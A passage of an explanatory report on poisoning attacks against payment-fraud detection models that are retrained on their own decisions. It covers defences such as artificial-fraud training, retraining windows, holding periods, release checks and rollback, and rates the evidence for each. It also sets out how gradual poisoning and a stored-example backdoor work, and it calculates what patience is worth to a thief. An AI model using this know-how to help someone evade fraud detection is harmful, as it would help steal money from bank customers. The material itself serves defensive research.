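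Customer profile features cause another problem because a fraud changes the features of the victim's later payments. If those payments are in other parts of the data, one fraud can affect several models. A bank could avoid this by keeping all of a customer's payments together. Thirty victims could then affect at most 30 models, however often the thief used their accounts, and 61 models would be enough, with about 80 frauds each. However, profile features could then not use other customers' payments. Even 61 models may be too many for some firms, since Laishram and Phoha considered an earlier scheme with 3 to 50 models very resource-intensive.

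Retraining weakens the guarantee that a certificate gives against poisoning. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose and Lessard (2025) point out that most certificates cover an attacker who alters a dataset once before training, and that an attacker who can watch the model learn may be much more powerful. They developed bounds for this second kind of attacker. At a bank, a contaminated model also affects which honest payments enter the next training set, so the attacker can influence more records than the fraudulent ones.

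A certificate also doesn't mean the decision was right. If models trained on clean data would miss a fraud, it guarantees only that poisoning didn't cause the mistake.

### Training on artificial frauds

The defence by Paladini and colleagues adapts adversarial training, in which developers create examples that fool a model and then train it on them with the correct labels. At each retraining, the bank takes these steps:

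1. It trains a preliminary model on its data, including any artificial frauds from earlier retrainings.
2. It picks random legitimate transfers made since the last retraining. It keeps each one's amount and time but changes details such as the recipient, network address and online session.
3. It recalculates the customer profile features and scores the altered copies with the preliminary model.
4. It discards the copies that the model flags. Those that fool the model replace the original transfers in the training data, with the label "fraud".
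5. It trains the final model on the result.

In one example, a customer sends €3,100 to an Italian account. The altered copy has the same amount and time, but a Spanish destination account, a different connection and no confirmation by text message.

The bank also creates follow-up frauds against the same customers. In each follow-up, every changed detail either gets a new value or repeats the value from the previous artificial fraud. Banks normally leave known frauds out of a customer's profile, so the procedure temporarily treats the earlier artificial frauds as legitimate. The profile used for the follow-ups then matches what it would be if a thief had got the first fraud accepted.

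Frauds with normal amounts and times don't defeat this defence, because the artificial frauds have normal amounts and times too. The defence does assume that the thief can't copy everything else about a normal payment. Paladini and colleagues designed the artificial frauds around stolen login details, and the assumption is reasonable when a thief uses those details on another device. But malware can redirect a payment within the victim's own session, and a scammer can persuade the victim to send the money herself. In both cases, only the recipient would look different.

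The researchers also assume that the bank knows how such attacks work in general and that its training data were clean beforehand.

### How much money did it save?

The table shows the average change in the stolen amount over the attacker's three plans when the bank retrained every two weeks. The amount still stolen is in brackets.

| Model | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | −99% (€1,330) | −100% (€0) | −76% (€102,420) |
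| Random forest | −93% (€3,836) | −83% (€14,000) | −70% (€89,213) |
| Support vector machine | −91% (€24,991) | −86% (€36,023) | −73% (€246,774) |
| Logistic regression | −75% (€62,960) | −72% (€87,184) | −56% (€294,690) |
| Neural network | −57% (€113,868) | −65% (€97,193) | −35% (€326,453) |
| Active learning | −6% (€49,463) | −56% (€25,364) | −24% (€206,770) |

XGBoost stopped the attack almost completely when the attacker had limited knowledge. When the attacker had full (white-box) knowledge, reductions for individual plans ranged from 18% for the neural network to 84% for the support vector machine. The bank still never detected the white-box attacker, but the attacker found fewer frauds that the model would accept, and found none in one of the runs against XGBoost.

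Active learning helped little in the black-box attacks. Against the conservative plan, its losses rose by 31.89%, from €46,622 to €61,491. The paper's introduction wrongly describes this figure as the smallest reduction among the limited-knowledge attacks. With weekly retraining, the active learning model's losses rose by up to 38.7%.

The active learning system combines an autoencoder with the same random forest that did so well alone, so the autoencoder may explain the difference. An autoencoder doesn't learn from fraud labels, so correctly labelled artificial frauds may not help it. Chance could also explain some of the smaller changes, because each result is an average of only three runs with different victims. It is a much less plausible explanation for the large, consistent reductions for XGBoost and the random forest.

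### The cost in false alarms

The defence increased false positives by 13% to 83%, depending on the model, but Paladini and colleagues don't say which model had which increase. Before the defence, XGBoost wrongly flagged about 8,500 legitimate transfers in the two-month test, so an increase in that range would add between 1,100 and 7,000. Its average loss in the black-box attacks fell by about €185,000, or between €26 and €164 per extra false alarm. In months without an attack of this kind, the bank would have the extra false alarms with little benefit.

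Some of the savings may come from making the models stricter. The researchers could have measured this by lowering the undefended models' thresholds until they produced as many false alarms as the defended ones, but they didn't report such a test. But strictness is unlikely to explain the whole result for XGBoost. Even with 83% more false alarms, it would have flagged about 9.2% of legitimate transfers, while the undefended active learning system flagged 9.4% and still lost an average of €53,000 to the black-box attacker.

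The tuning also favoured the defence, because it used samples of the attacker's frauds, which a real bank would not have in advance. The researchers tried different shares of artificial frauds and chose the one that best caught transactions from their own earlier white-box attacks, provided that false positives no more than doubled. The chosen share was 10% for XGBoost and 50% for the support vector machine.

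### Why first attempts are easier to stop

The defence worked mainly by catching the attacker's first frauds. In the black-box attacks, the median time to detection fell from 11 or 12 days to less than three for XGBoost, the random forest and active learning. Once the account is on hold, the attacker can't use it for larger thefts or to further contaminate the training data.

Later frauds were harder to catch. When the grey-box attacker followed the greedy plan against the support vector machine, the defence raised the share of victims whose accounts the bank put on hold from 58% to 96% and cut the total stolen by 68%. But the average weekly growth in the stolen amount rose from 83% to 256%. With so few victims left, one large theft can change this average a great deal.

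Paladini and colleagues attribute the difference to the model already being poisoned once it has accepted a first fraud, and gradually adapting to the attacker's behaviour. The victim's changed profile could have a similar effect, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

A mismatch in the training examples probably contributed too. A real attacker steals larger sums over time, but the artificial follow-up frauds keep the amounts of the honest transfers they were made from. The researchers kept these amounts to avoid building their simulated attacker's rules into the defence, and they suggest that future versions could use increasing amounts.

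Only the white-box attacker, who tested frauds on a copy of the defended model, had adapted to the defence. The black-box and grey-box attackers prepared for an ordinary model, and Paladini and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work. An attacker who knew about the defence but had no copy of the model might do better than those two and worse than the white-box attacker. Against XGBoost, that would mean stealing between almost nothing and about €100,000.

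### Filters and standard adversarial training at the same bank

Paladini and colleagues also tested two outlier filters on the same six models, one based on distances to neighbouring records and the other on an autoencoder. Across the three levels of attacker knowledge, the average loss was lower than in the undefended models in 18 of 36 comparisons and higher in the other 18. With the autoencoder filter, the random forest's losses were 46% higher against the black-box attacker and 32% lower against the grey-box attacker, a difference that again probably reflects the random choice of victims.

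Standard adversarial training, which adds small calculated changes directly to the model's inputs, was tested only on the neural network. Losses rose by 13% in the black-box attacks, but fell by 4% in the grey-box attacks and 6% in the white-box attacks. The method's training examples may not correspond to any payment a thief could make, because a thief can't change the customer profile features directly.

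### A streaming test from October 2026

Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, tested adversarial training on five models that learn continuously from the network traffic of internet-connected devices. In one attack they reversed randomly chosen labels, and in the other they added random noise to the features. Their defence applied the same kind of attack to each batch of training data again and trained the model on both versions. The table gives accuracy without and then with the defence:

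| Model | No labels reversed | 40% reversed | All reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding tree | 94% → 6% | 94% → 6% | 6% → 6% |
| Hoeffding adaptive tree | 94% → 94% | 94% → 6% | 6% → 70% |
| Leveraging bagging | 90% → 43% | 19% → 30% | 6% → 54% |
| Streaming random patches | 94% → 11% | 29% → 15% | 6% → 91% |
| Adaptive random forest | 94% → 12% | 84% → 8% | 6% → 6% |

The paper concludes that adversarial training is effective, but the large gains appear only when every label is wrong. When no labels were reversed, the defence made four of the five models much less accurate. A likely reason is that the defence itself reverses labels, which, with two classes, gives correct labels only where the attacker has already made them wrong.

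Even the 94% accuracy of several undefended models is less impressive than it looks, because their other scores match those of a model that gives every record the more common label.

Noise did much less damage. Each changed feature moved by up to 10% of its range, and the labels stayed the same. With noise on every record, the undefended models were still 93% to 94% accurate, while the defended ones ranged from 72% to 94%. Nwokoye and colleagues leave repeated runs and tests of statistical significance to future work.

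Neither attack closely resembles payment fraud. Accepted frauds cause label errors only from "fraud" to "legitimate". Such errors affected at most 0.024% of transfers in the limited-knowledge Milan attacks, compared with 40% or all of the records here. The Milan attacker also chose frauds to suit each victim, which random noise does not do.

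## How should retraining be scheduled, checked and reversed?

A bank that can't reliably clean its training data can still choose when to retrain, which payments to train on, and whether to release the new model or return to an older one. These choices can limit an attacker's influence even if nobody recognises the attack. Most of them make the model slower to learn about new fraud, and researchers have tested few of them against a gradual attack on payments.

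### How often to retrain

Retraining less often gives an attacker fewer chances to shift the model, but more contaminated payments build up before each retraining. The Milan simulations suggested little difference between retraining weekly and every two weeks, while the Coinbase comparison suggested that waiting lowers recall somewhat. Resisting poisoning is therefore a weak reason to retrain less often, although neither Milan study tested intervals longer than two weeks.

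A bank can also retrain when a measurement triggers it. *When to Retrain* compares a fixed schedule with two kinds of trigger in 3,933 simulated runs, allowing each policy only 5, 10 or 20 retrainings. The table shows average accuracy on artificial data after a change in behaviour, for models that stayed fixed between retrainings:

| Policy | Abrupt change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
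| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Retrain when errors pass a threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| Retrain when ADWIN signals drift | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The error threshold often triggered retraining in response to random noise, leaving no retrainings for when the real change came. The ADWIN drift detector missed most gradual changes. The triggers did better only when behaviour kept switching back and forth, and that advantage could be due to chance.

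Two malware studies are more favourable to triggers. *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025) reports comparable accuracy from retraining on a schedule and retraining only after drift. In *Efficient Concept Drift Handling for Batch Android Malware Detection Models* (2023), a trigger lowered performance by 2.3% on average but needed far fewer retrainings. Triggers may work less well for fraud, because frauds are so rare that the measured error rate fluctuates. *When to Retrain* reports that, on a public set of 590,000 transactions, false alarms caused every ADWIN retraining in 51 of 54 configurations.

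None of these comparisons includes an attacker. A fixed schedule has a further advantage when there is one, because a fraudster can't trigger early retraining by setting off an alarm.

The same experiments showed no practical benefit from any retraining schedule when the model also learned from each new example as it arrived. But in those experiments, the correct label arrived immediately. A bank's model that learned this way would treat each accepted fraud as legitimate before the victim could report it.

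Preparation time also limits how often a model can be retrained. In one setting, a new model was due every 500 steps but took 520 steps to train and deploy, so every second retraining had to be skipped. A bank that adds five weeks of checks to a monthly schedule will retrain every two months, unless it prepares several models at once.

### Window length and recency weights

Suppose that an attacker has been active for 60 days. The attacker's influence depends partly on how much of the training data comes from those 60 days, and the clean-up depends on how long those payments stay there. If the number of payments is constant, the shares are:

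| Training data | Share from the last 60 days | Share from those same payments six months later |
|---|---|---|
| 90-day window | 67% | 0% |
| 180-day window | 33% | 0% |
| 365-day window | 16% | 16% |
| Weights halving every 30 days | 75% | 1% |
| Weights halving every 120 days | 29% | 10% |

The steepest weights give recent payments more than four times the influence they have in the 365-day window. Six months later, these weights have almost erased the contamination, while the 365-day window still contains all of it. The 120-day half-life is close to the one in the Paladini study.

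Most evidence about window length concerns accuracy. *Is Your Anomaly Detector Ready for Change?* (2023) compared sliding windows with full-history retraining for detectors that monitor IT systems, and got its best results from sliding windows. The best length can differ within one dataset. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, trained models to sort news headlines into 41 categories. Training on the latest 12 months instead of the latest month lowered accuracy on world news from 59% to 26% but raised it on travel from 52% to 62%. A bank may likewise need recent data for a fast-changing scam and a long history for a rare, stable one.

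Wang and Feizi also use timing to limit an attack. They train a separate model on each month of data and let the latest models vote. An attacker can add any number of records, but can't backdate them. If there are 24 monthly models and the attack began five months ago, at most five of them were trained on poisoned data. The attack can't change a decision if at least 13 of the other 19 models agree on it, because 13 is a majority of 24.

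In tests on 91,329 headlines, this system provably resisted attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier for a sizeable share of the headlines, with little loss of ordinary accuracy. The loss could be much larger for fraud, because the voting rule that prevents a few newly poisoned models from outvoting the older ones also prevents a few new models that have learned to catch a new scam from doing so. If the older models all accept the scam, it could take 13 months for most of the 24 models to learn to catch it.

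A late fraud report can change the label of a payment that an older model was trained on, so the bank would have to retrain that model too. Customer profile features weaken the guarantee, as they do for other voting methods.

### Stored examples that never expire

Some systems store old examples and mix them into every update, which is called replay. Replay stops a model from forgetting old kinds of attack when it learns new ones, but a contaminated example can stay in the store long after it would have left a sliding window.

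*Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (Ariffin, Haris and colleagues, 2026) tested replay on 1.1 million network traffic records. The model was trained in four stages, each with two new classes of traffic. Without replay, its final accuracy was 0.5%, because it had forgotten nearly everything from the first three stages. With replay from a store of 10% of the earlier training data, its final accuracy was 99.9%.

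They then assumed that an attacker could edit the store. When the attacker changed every stored label to a wrong one, accuracy fell to 0.5% even if the store held only 1% of the earlier data, a drop that anyone watching the model would notice. In the second attack, a backdoor, the attacker added a trigger to some stored records by changing their timing features and labelled those records harmless. Overall accuracy stayed between 97.8% and 99.9%, but in the six valid measurements the model accepted 95% to 100% of the malicious traffic with the trigger. The other three measurements gave impossible success rates of up to 220%, which the researchers attribute to very small samples and to test data that still contained triggers from an earlier stage.

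The experiment doesn't show how long the effects of a single poisoning last, because the attacker poisoned the store again after every stage. It also used only one dataset and one random seed. A fraudster who can only make payments has much less control than someone who can edit the store.

Replay can prolong contamination because it reuses stored examples in later updates. If a bank replaces a random tenth of its stored examples each month, about half of the accepted frauds in the store will still be there after six and a half months, and every update in between will have used them. A 90-day window would have dropped them all after three months. However, Hu and Duan found that clean stored examples helped a model resist repeated pushes in one direction, so the store can also be a defence.

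Ariffin and colleagues recommend protecting the store of past payments from changes, auditing it for anomalies and periodically checking its labels. A bank should also link each stored payment to its current label. If the store instead keeps a copy of the label from the day the payment was added, a late fraud report will correct the main records but not the copy, and every update will keep training the model on the wrong label.

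### Holding payments back until reports arrive

A holding period gives victims time to report before a payment enters the training data. Let the bank leave out the latest H days of a span of W days. With the same assumptions about reporting as before, the mislabelled share of accepted frauds becomes

M = (1 − q) + q · (L / (W − H)) · (exp(−H/L) − exp(−W/L))

Take q as 80%, the mean delay L as 30 days and W as 180 days. With H at 60, the calculation is

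M = 0.2 + 0.8 · (30/120) · (0.135 − 0.002) ≈ 0.23

compared with 0.33 when H is zero. The last column of the table gives the age of the newest payment the model has learned from when the next monthly retraining is due:

| Latest days left out | Mislabelled share | Age of newest training payment at the next retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 30 days |
| 14 | 29% | 44 days |
| 30 | 26% | 60 days |
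| 60 | 23% | 90 days |
| 90 | 21% | 120 days |

The first month of waiting for fraud reports helps much more than the second, and no amount of waiting will identify the fifth of frauds that are never reported. With a 60-day holding period, the model's training data lacks the most recent two months of behaviour on the day it goes into use.

Waiting helps more when fraud is growing. If the number of accepted frauds rises by 21% a week, a 60-day holding period lowers the mislabelled share from 56% to 25%.

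The delay can also keep an attack out of the training data. The attacks in the Milan simulations lasted about two months, so a 60-day holding period would have excluded their frauds from every retraining until the attacks were over. Neither study tested this, but the experiment would be informative because any remaining growth in the thefts could not have come from contaminated training data.

Customer profiles normally update straight away, so a holding period for training data does not protect them. A bank could calculate some profile features only from older payments, but others, such as the number of payments in the last ten minutes, must be current. As a compromise, the bank could give the model both delayed and current versions of a feature, so that it can distinguish a long-familiar recipient from one who became familiar only last week.

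### Using confirmed fraud immediately

A bank can add confirmed frauds to the training data immediately and delay only the payments it presumes to be legitimate. The model then learns about new fraud sooner, but its training data for the latest weeks is biased because it contains only confirmed frauds.

Under the assumptions above, victims will have reported about 45% of the accepted frauds from the latest 60 days. Adding these frauds increases the number of correctly labelled accepted frauds by about 29% but adds no legitimate examples, so the model will overestimate how common fraud is. The bank can correct the average estimate by changing the weights, but it can't correct for patterns that exist only in recent data.

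Suppose the bank launched a new payment service 40 days ago. It has handled 10,000 payments, of which 20 were fraudulent, and victims have reported seven of those. The training data contain the seven reported frauds and none of the 9,980 honest payments. The service's true fraud rate is 0.2%, but all its payments in the training data are fraudulent, so the model may start blocking the service. Christmas shopping or the release of a new phone could cause the same problem.

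Dal Pozzolo reduces this bias by training one model on investigators' feedback and another on labels that arrive late. The feedback includes payments that investigators checked and found genuine, so the recent data contain both classes. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) also describes this approach.

Confirming fraud has to take more than a complaint, or customers who make false disputes will be able to change the next model within days. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) draws on work against spam and abuse at Google to advise against letting user feedback trigger penalties directly. He recommends first checking whether the feedback is authentic and combining it with other signals.

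### Limiting the influence of one source

Bursztein also recommends that no small group of users or network addresses supply a large part of the training data. A developer can limit the number of examples from each source or give each additional example from the same source less weight.

In the evening-transfer example, a gang made 400 scam transfers among 10,000 honest ones. Suppose the money went to ten accounts, 40 transfers each, and nobody complained. If the bank trains on at most five presumed-legitimate transfers per recipient, the gang supplies 50 examples instead of 400. Its share of the training examples for this kind of transfer falls from 3.8% to about 0.5%, provided few honest recipients exceed the limit.

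The same rule would badly distort the data on ordinary shopping. If the second payment to a recipient counts as a half, the third as a third and so on, 40 payments count as about four, and a million payments to a supermarket count as only about 14. The bank would have to use looser limits for established merchants, which a gang that controlled such a merchant could exploit.

Limits per customer would have had little effect in the Milan simulations. The largest limited-knowledge attack in the Paladini study placed about 114 frauds in thirty accounts, or roughly four per customer, so a limit of ten per customer would rarely have removed any. Limits per recipient are more promising, as they were for monitoring.

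A gang can get around a limit on each account by opening more accounts. The bank therefore needs to treat accounts as one source if they share a device or an address, or if money moves quickly between them. By a rough estimate from Kloft and Laskov's formula, a linked group limited to 1% of the examples of one kind can move a simple centre by about 0.01 radii. Ten such groups that the bank fails to connect can together move it by 0.11. But a bank that links accounts too readily will reduce the influence of families, student residences and small firms, and may raise more false alarms about them.

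The limit should normally apply only to presumed-legitimate payments. If the bank also limited confirmed frauds, it would throw away examples from the gangs it knows most about.

### Reviewing accepted payments at random

Alerts and complaints reveal little of the fraud that the model accepts and the victim overlooks. Investigators can find some of it by checking a random sample of accepted payments, because random selection doesn't depend on an alert or a complaint.

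When fraud is rare, investigators who check accepted payments at random must check many to find each fraud. The model in the first section's table accepted 98,500 payments, of which 300 were fraudulent. Investigators who checked 1,000 of the accepted payments at random would find about three frauds, and would have a 5% chance of finding none.

Sampling some kinds of payment more heavily is more efficient. If the bank checks 100 of the 10,400 evening transfers in the scam example, it can expect to find about four frauds and has a 98% chance of finding at least one. When it trains on these payments, it has to allow for the extra sampling by counting a payment that had a 1% chance of selection as 100 payments, and one that had a 10% chance as ten. Every kind of payment needs some chance of selection, or the bank will again have no labels for the kinds it doesn't check.

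Investigators can also use random review to estimate how many frauds go unreported. Suppose that customers have reported 240 frauds among 100,000 payments accepted six months ago, and investigators check a random 5,000 of the other payments and find three more. Scaled up, this suggests about 60 unreported frauds, so victims reported 240 of 300 and q is 80%. Because the sample contains only three frauds, the 95% confidence interval for q is wide, from about 58% to 95%. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues assumed that investigators can make 100 checks a day. At that rate, checking 5,000 payments would take the whole team 50 days.

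Scam victims and the owners of mule accounts can still mislead investigators. Checking old payments helps with the victims, because more of them will have realised they were scammed, but it does little about the mules unless staff also trace the money.

### Why accuracy isn't enough for a release check

Suppose a bank processes a million payments, including the 400 evening scams. The current model catches all 400 and the new one accepts them all. Overall accuracy falls by 0.04 percentage points. If the new model also blocks 400 fewer honest payments elsewhere, accuracy doesn't change.

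Ariffin and colleagues measured a similar effect. With the smallest store, the backdoor lowered accuracy from 99.95% to 99.92%, but in the one valid measurement the model accepted all the malicious traffic that contained the trigger. A bank therefore has to check each kind of payment separately and examine individual decisions that have changed.

The simplest way to compare the new model with the current one is to have both score the same live payments while the bank acts only on the current model's scores. Bursztein calls this a dark launch and suggests two alternatives, running the models on past data or splitting live traffic between them. The bank should also include at least one older, frozen model in the comparison to show how much the models have changed over successive retrainings.

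For a fair comparison, both models should block the same share of payments. If both block 0.5% of a million payments, each blocks 5,000. Suppose 1,000 payments change from "reject" to "accept" and another 1,000 change the other way. A team that can check 100 payments a day could check all the newly accepted ones in ten days, or a sample of them much sooner.

Staff need to review the payments that the current model blocks but the new model would accept, because blocked payments rarely get a reliable label. They can start with groups of payments that share a recipient or score just below the new model's threshold. Many will be legitimate payments that the current model wrongly blocked, which are the errors the bank wanted retraining to correct.

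### Replaying known and simulated fraud

Bursztein recommends a "golden" set of attacks and normal examples that a new model must classify correctly before release. For a bank, this set would include confirmed frauds of each important type, with the customer profiles from the time of each fraud. The bank has to keep these examples out of the training data, or the model may recognise them without being able to catch similar fraud.

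A small test set can't establish that a new model is slightly worse than the current one. Suppose the set contains 50 frauds of one type. The current model catches 40, and the new one misses four of those and catches no others. If each change were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, all four would go in the same direction one time in eight. The bank has reason to look at those four payments, but not enough evidence to reject the model on the numbers alone.

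Old frauds also don't reliably show what a well-informed attacker would do, as Ventura's results showed, so the bank could add simulated attacks like those Paladini and colleagues built from two real bank datasets. It would run the same sequences of payments against the new, current and frozen models and record how far each sequence got before the model blocked it. Each sequence should run both with and without the earlier frauds in the victim's profile. A bank that also trains on artificial frauds needs a separate set of them for this test. The tests can find only weaknesses that someone has thought to test for.

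### What a trial on live data costs

Many software firms first release a new version to a small share of users, a practice called a canary release. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on 13 data streams, including electricity, weather and flight data but no fraud data. A retrained model had to pass a two-stage trial before it replaced the current one. They scored results by counting correct predictions and subtracting penalties for retraining, alerts and rollbacks.

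Adding the trial to a policy that retrained after each drift signal lowered the score on 11 of the 13 streams and raised it on one. Removing the trial from the full system raised the score on 11 of 13. The trial rejected many models that would have been improvements, up to 57 in one run. In these comparisons, the penalty for retraining was very low, equal to that for a single wrong prediction. When the penalty was much higher, the full system beat the simpler policies on four streams.

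A live trial can reveal a badly broken model, but it is a poor test for a small weakness caused by gradual poisoning, because it includes few frauds and the bank has to wait weeks for the labels. If the new model handles 10% of a million payments and 1 payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, the trial will include about 100 frauds. A drop from 70 frauds caught to 65 would be within ordinary chance variation.

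### When rollback helps

A bank that keeps its old models can quickly return to one. Sadeghian and colleagues tested this kind of rollback by corrupting flight data in a way that their first filter would miss. In 22 of 30 runs, the system rolled back a new model after the corruption began. Over 539,383 flights, it still scored about 25,800 lower on average than a policy that retrained and released each model, a gap of nearly five percentage points of accuracy. The corruption never stopped, and the researchers attribute part of the gap to their system's smaller training sets. No attacker chose the changes, so the result is limited evidence about poisoning, but it does show that a rollback can work as designed and still leave the bank worse off.

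The reason for a rollback should determine when retraining can resume. In the same system, a rollback caused by corrupted data normally blocks retraining until the data are clean, while one caused by poor performance allows early retraining if the old model gets much worse. In a follow-up test designed after the main results, the early retraining rule let the system resume learning when a single fixed waiting time would have prevented it. For a bank, retraining straight after a rollback makes little sense if the suspect payments are still in the data, because the new model will learn from them again.

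### Repairing the data and the profiles

Suppose a bank retrains on the first of each month, using the latest 180 days of data with no holding period. On 5 October it discovers a series of frauds that began on 10 June. The July to October models have all learned from contaminated data, and the last clean one dates from 1 June. If the bank returns to that model, it loses four months of learning about other fraud. It may do better to keep the October model for a few days and block payments to the recipients it has identified.

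To find out which models are affected, the bank needs data lineage, which is a record of the payments, labels, weights and feature calculations used to train each model. The record has to include the labels as they were when the model was trained. If the bank stores only today's corrected labels, it can't reconstruct the July model's training data.

The repair can then follow these steps:

1. Staff trace the accounts and recipients linked to the frauds, and correct the labels of every payment they can confirm.
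2. The bank removes the frauds from the victims' histories and recalculates their current profiles.
3. It also recalculates the features of later payments in the training data. A fraud on 10 June affects a 30-day count for all of that customer's payments until 10 July, including the honest ones.
4. It retrains with confirmed frauds labelled as fraud, and leaves out payments from accounts that are only suspect.
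5. The repaired model goes through the same release checks as any other.

Relabeling confirmed frauds is better than deleting them, because the model needs examples of the attack to become stricter. Leaving out suspect accounts is a precaution, but if most of their owners are honest and have something in common, such as having recently moved to the country, the repaired model will be trained on fewer examples of people like them and may block more of their payments.

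In an attack like the ones in Milan, repairing the contaminated profiles may matter more than rolling back the model, because a model from before the attack would still use them. No published experiment has compared the two.

Bursztein advises firms to develop and test a recovery process before they need it, including a way to delay or halt processing and a list of people to call. A bank could rehearse by marking some harmless payments as suspect and timing how long its staff take to find every model and profile those payments affected.

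### Costs and strength of evidence

In this table, "tested" means a published experiment, "calculated" means a result that follows from stated assumptions, and "judgement" means reasoning or practitioners' advice without a measured test.

| Policy | What it could prevent | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain less often | Many small steps by an attacker | Slower learning about new fraud | Tested on bank data: little difference between one and two weeks |
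| Longer window or gentler weights | Rapid influence from recent payments | Slower learning and a longer clean-up | Calculated for poisoning; accuracy tested outside payments |
| Vote among monthly models | Attacks that began recently | New fraud may take a year to win a majority | Proven under stated assumptions; tested on news headlines by Wang and Feizi |
| Holding period | Learning from frauds before victims report them | The newest behaviour is missing | Calculated; no known test against gradual poisoning |
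| Early use of confirmed fraud | Delay in learning about new fraud | Bias against new kinds of honest payment | Separate models tested on card data, without an attacker |
| Limits per source | One gang supplying many examples | Less accurate data on busy recipients and linked households | Judgement, including advice from Bursztein |
| Random review | Blind spots in accepted payments | Investigators' time | Calculated; benefit against poisoning untested |
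| Live trial before release | Use of a badly broken model | Rejection of useful updates | Tested by Sadeghian and colleagues: lower scores on 11 of 13 streams, without fraud data or an attacker |
| Replay of frauds and review of changed decisions | Local weaknesses that accuracy hides | Staff time and upkeep of the test set | Judgement |
| Rollback | Continued use of a contaminated model | Loss of recent learning | Tested on corrupted flight data: did not prevent the loss |
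| Profile repair and retraining without suspect accounts | Contamination that survives a rollback | Detailed records, and the loss of some honest examples | Judgement |
| Protection of stored examples | Repeated learning from old contamination | Audits and label updates | Damage tested by Ariffin and colleagues; protection is judgement |

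## Has this happened in practice, and what do regulators expect?

How much a bank should spend on these policies depends partly on whether anyone attempts the attack. There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of criminals deliberately influencing the retraining of a payment-fraud model. The nearest confirmed case is spammers' repeated attempts to shift Gmail's spam filter. US banking regulators' guidance on models doesn't mention poisoning. The EU's AI Act includes a duty to guard against it, but that duty generally doesn't cover fraud detection.

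### From spam filters to payments

Gmail users can report that the filter wrongly marked a message as spam. Bursztein writes that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly abused this by reporting huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein doesn't say whether any of them changed the filter.

The US standards institute, NIST (2025), includes attacks on Gmail in a short list of real poisoning cases. It dates the attempts to about 2016 and says attackers sent millions of emails, but it doesn't mention false reports. The two accounts may describe different campaigns, but Bursztein's is better evidence because it comes from the company under attack.

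Unlike these spammers, a fraudster doesn't need to file false reports, because an unreported fraud is mislabeled as legitimate anyway. But every payment requires an account and some money, while a spammer can report thousands of messages at almost no cost.

NIST's other two examples are Microsoft's chatbot Tay and the file-scanning service VirusTotal. Microsoft took Tay offline in 2016, less than 24 hours after releasing it on Twitter, because users had taught it to misbehave. In the VirusTotal case, someone submitted many slightly different versions of one family of ransomware. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed that all the samples had the same compile time and found that someone had used a code-rewriting tool to produce them. Some versions couldn't run but were still classified as that ransomware. NIST points out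 that in all three cases the attackers relied on the operator continuing to update the system after release.

The evidence for payments consists of experiments and stories. Help Net Security's *How data manipulation could be used to trick fraud detection algorithms* (2021) describes an attack on models that predict whether a shopper will pay for an order. The shop labels unpaid orders as fraud, so an attacker can change an order's label by paying late, but a thief using someone else's bank account can't control the label in this way.

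The researchers generated a small artificial dataset and calculated which added orders would do the most damage. Adding 100 of them cut the accuracy of a linear model from 91.5% to 56% and that of a support vector machine from 95% to 81.5%. A narrower attack, meant to get chosen orders accepted, needed only 21 added orders against the linear model and 12 against the support vector machine. The article doesn't give the size of the dataset, so these counts can't be converted into a share of a real shop's orders.

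*AI-Powered Payment Manipulation*, an article by Liminal, a company that stores digital assets, describes a payment firm that falls victim to poisoning. The article labels this a scenario, but someone who read only a summary could mistake it for a real incident.

| Case | Grade of evidence | What it lacks as evidence about payment fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail, 2017–2018 | Confirmed attempts | Any sign that the filter changed |
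| Tay, 2016 | Confirmed incident | A financial motive, and periodic retraining |
| VirusTotal | Investigators' inference | Proof of who did it and why |
| Online shop, 2021 | Laboratory demonstration | Real orders and a real attacker |
| Payment firm in Liminal's article | Invented scenario | A real event |

### Why the lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence

A bank could suffer gradual poisoning without recognising it. Its staff would see fraud losses rise, but that also happens when a new scam spreads or a gang gets better at evading detection. To confirm a deliberate attack, they would need old models and training records to show that retraining had changed the model's decisions, and probably a confession or seized messages to show that the criminals had intended this.

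Banks also have good reasons not to publish the details of an attack, which could embarrass them and help other criminals. If, for example, banks noticed one attack in five, recognised a quarter of those as deliberate poisoning and published a fifth of the cases they recognised, only one attack in 100 would become public. If there had been 20 attacks, the chance that none was public would be about 82%. If one attack in ten became public, the chance would be about 12%.

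Firms and prosecutors sometimes disclose attacks on other machine-learning systems. NIST cites the identity-checking company ID.me, which found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People used masks, deepfakes and other people's photographs to try to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently. According to US prosecutors, one man wore various wigs to get fake driving licences verified in a $2.5 million fraud. The lack of similar reports about poisoned payment models is therefore some evidence that such attacks are rare, but an attempt to fool a face check is much easier to recognise than a gradual change in a model.

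### Does patience pay?

A thief who controls an account can try to empty it at once or take small sums for weeks. Let A be the first payment, g the weekly growth in payments, and h the weekly chance of losing the account because the victim complains or the bank blocks it. If the first payment succeeds, the expected total over n weeks is

A · (1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹), where k = (1 + g)(1 − h)

Suppose the thief starts with €300 and continues for eight weeks. Suppose also that payments could grow by 15% a week against a model that never retrained, and by 20% against one that learned from the accepted frauds. The difference between the two totals is what poisoning is worth to the thief:

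| Weekly chance of losing the account | Total with 15% growth | Total with 20% growth | Value of poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €2,716 | €3,191 | €475 |
| 30% | €1,267 | €1,410 | €143 |
| 50% | €697 | €737 | €40 |

If a single attempt to take €3,000 has a 30% chance of success, its expected value is €900. A patient thief would expect to take more than that in the first two rows of the table, but most of the gain comes from keeping the account, which the thief could also do through evasion alone. The growth rates in the table are invented, and the Milan simulations don't show how much retraining adds.

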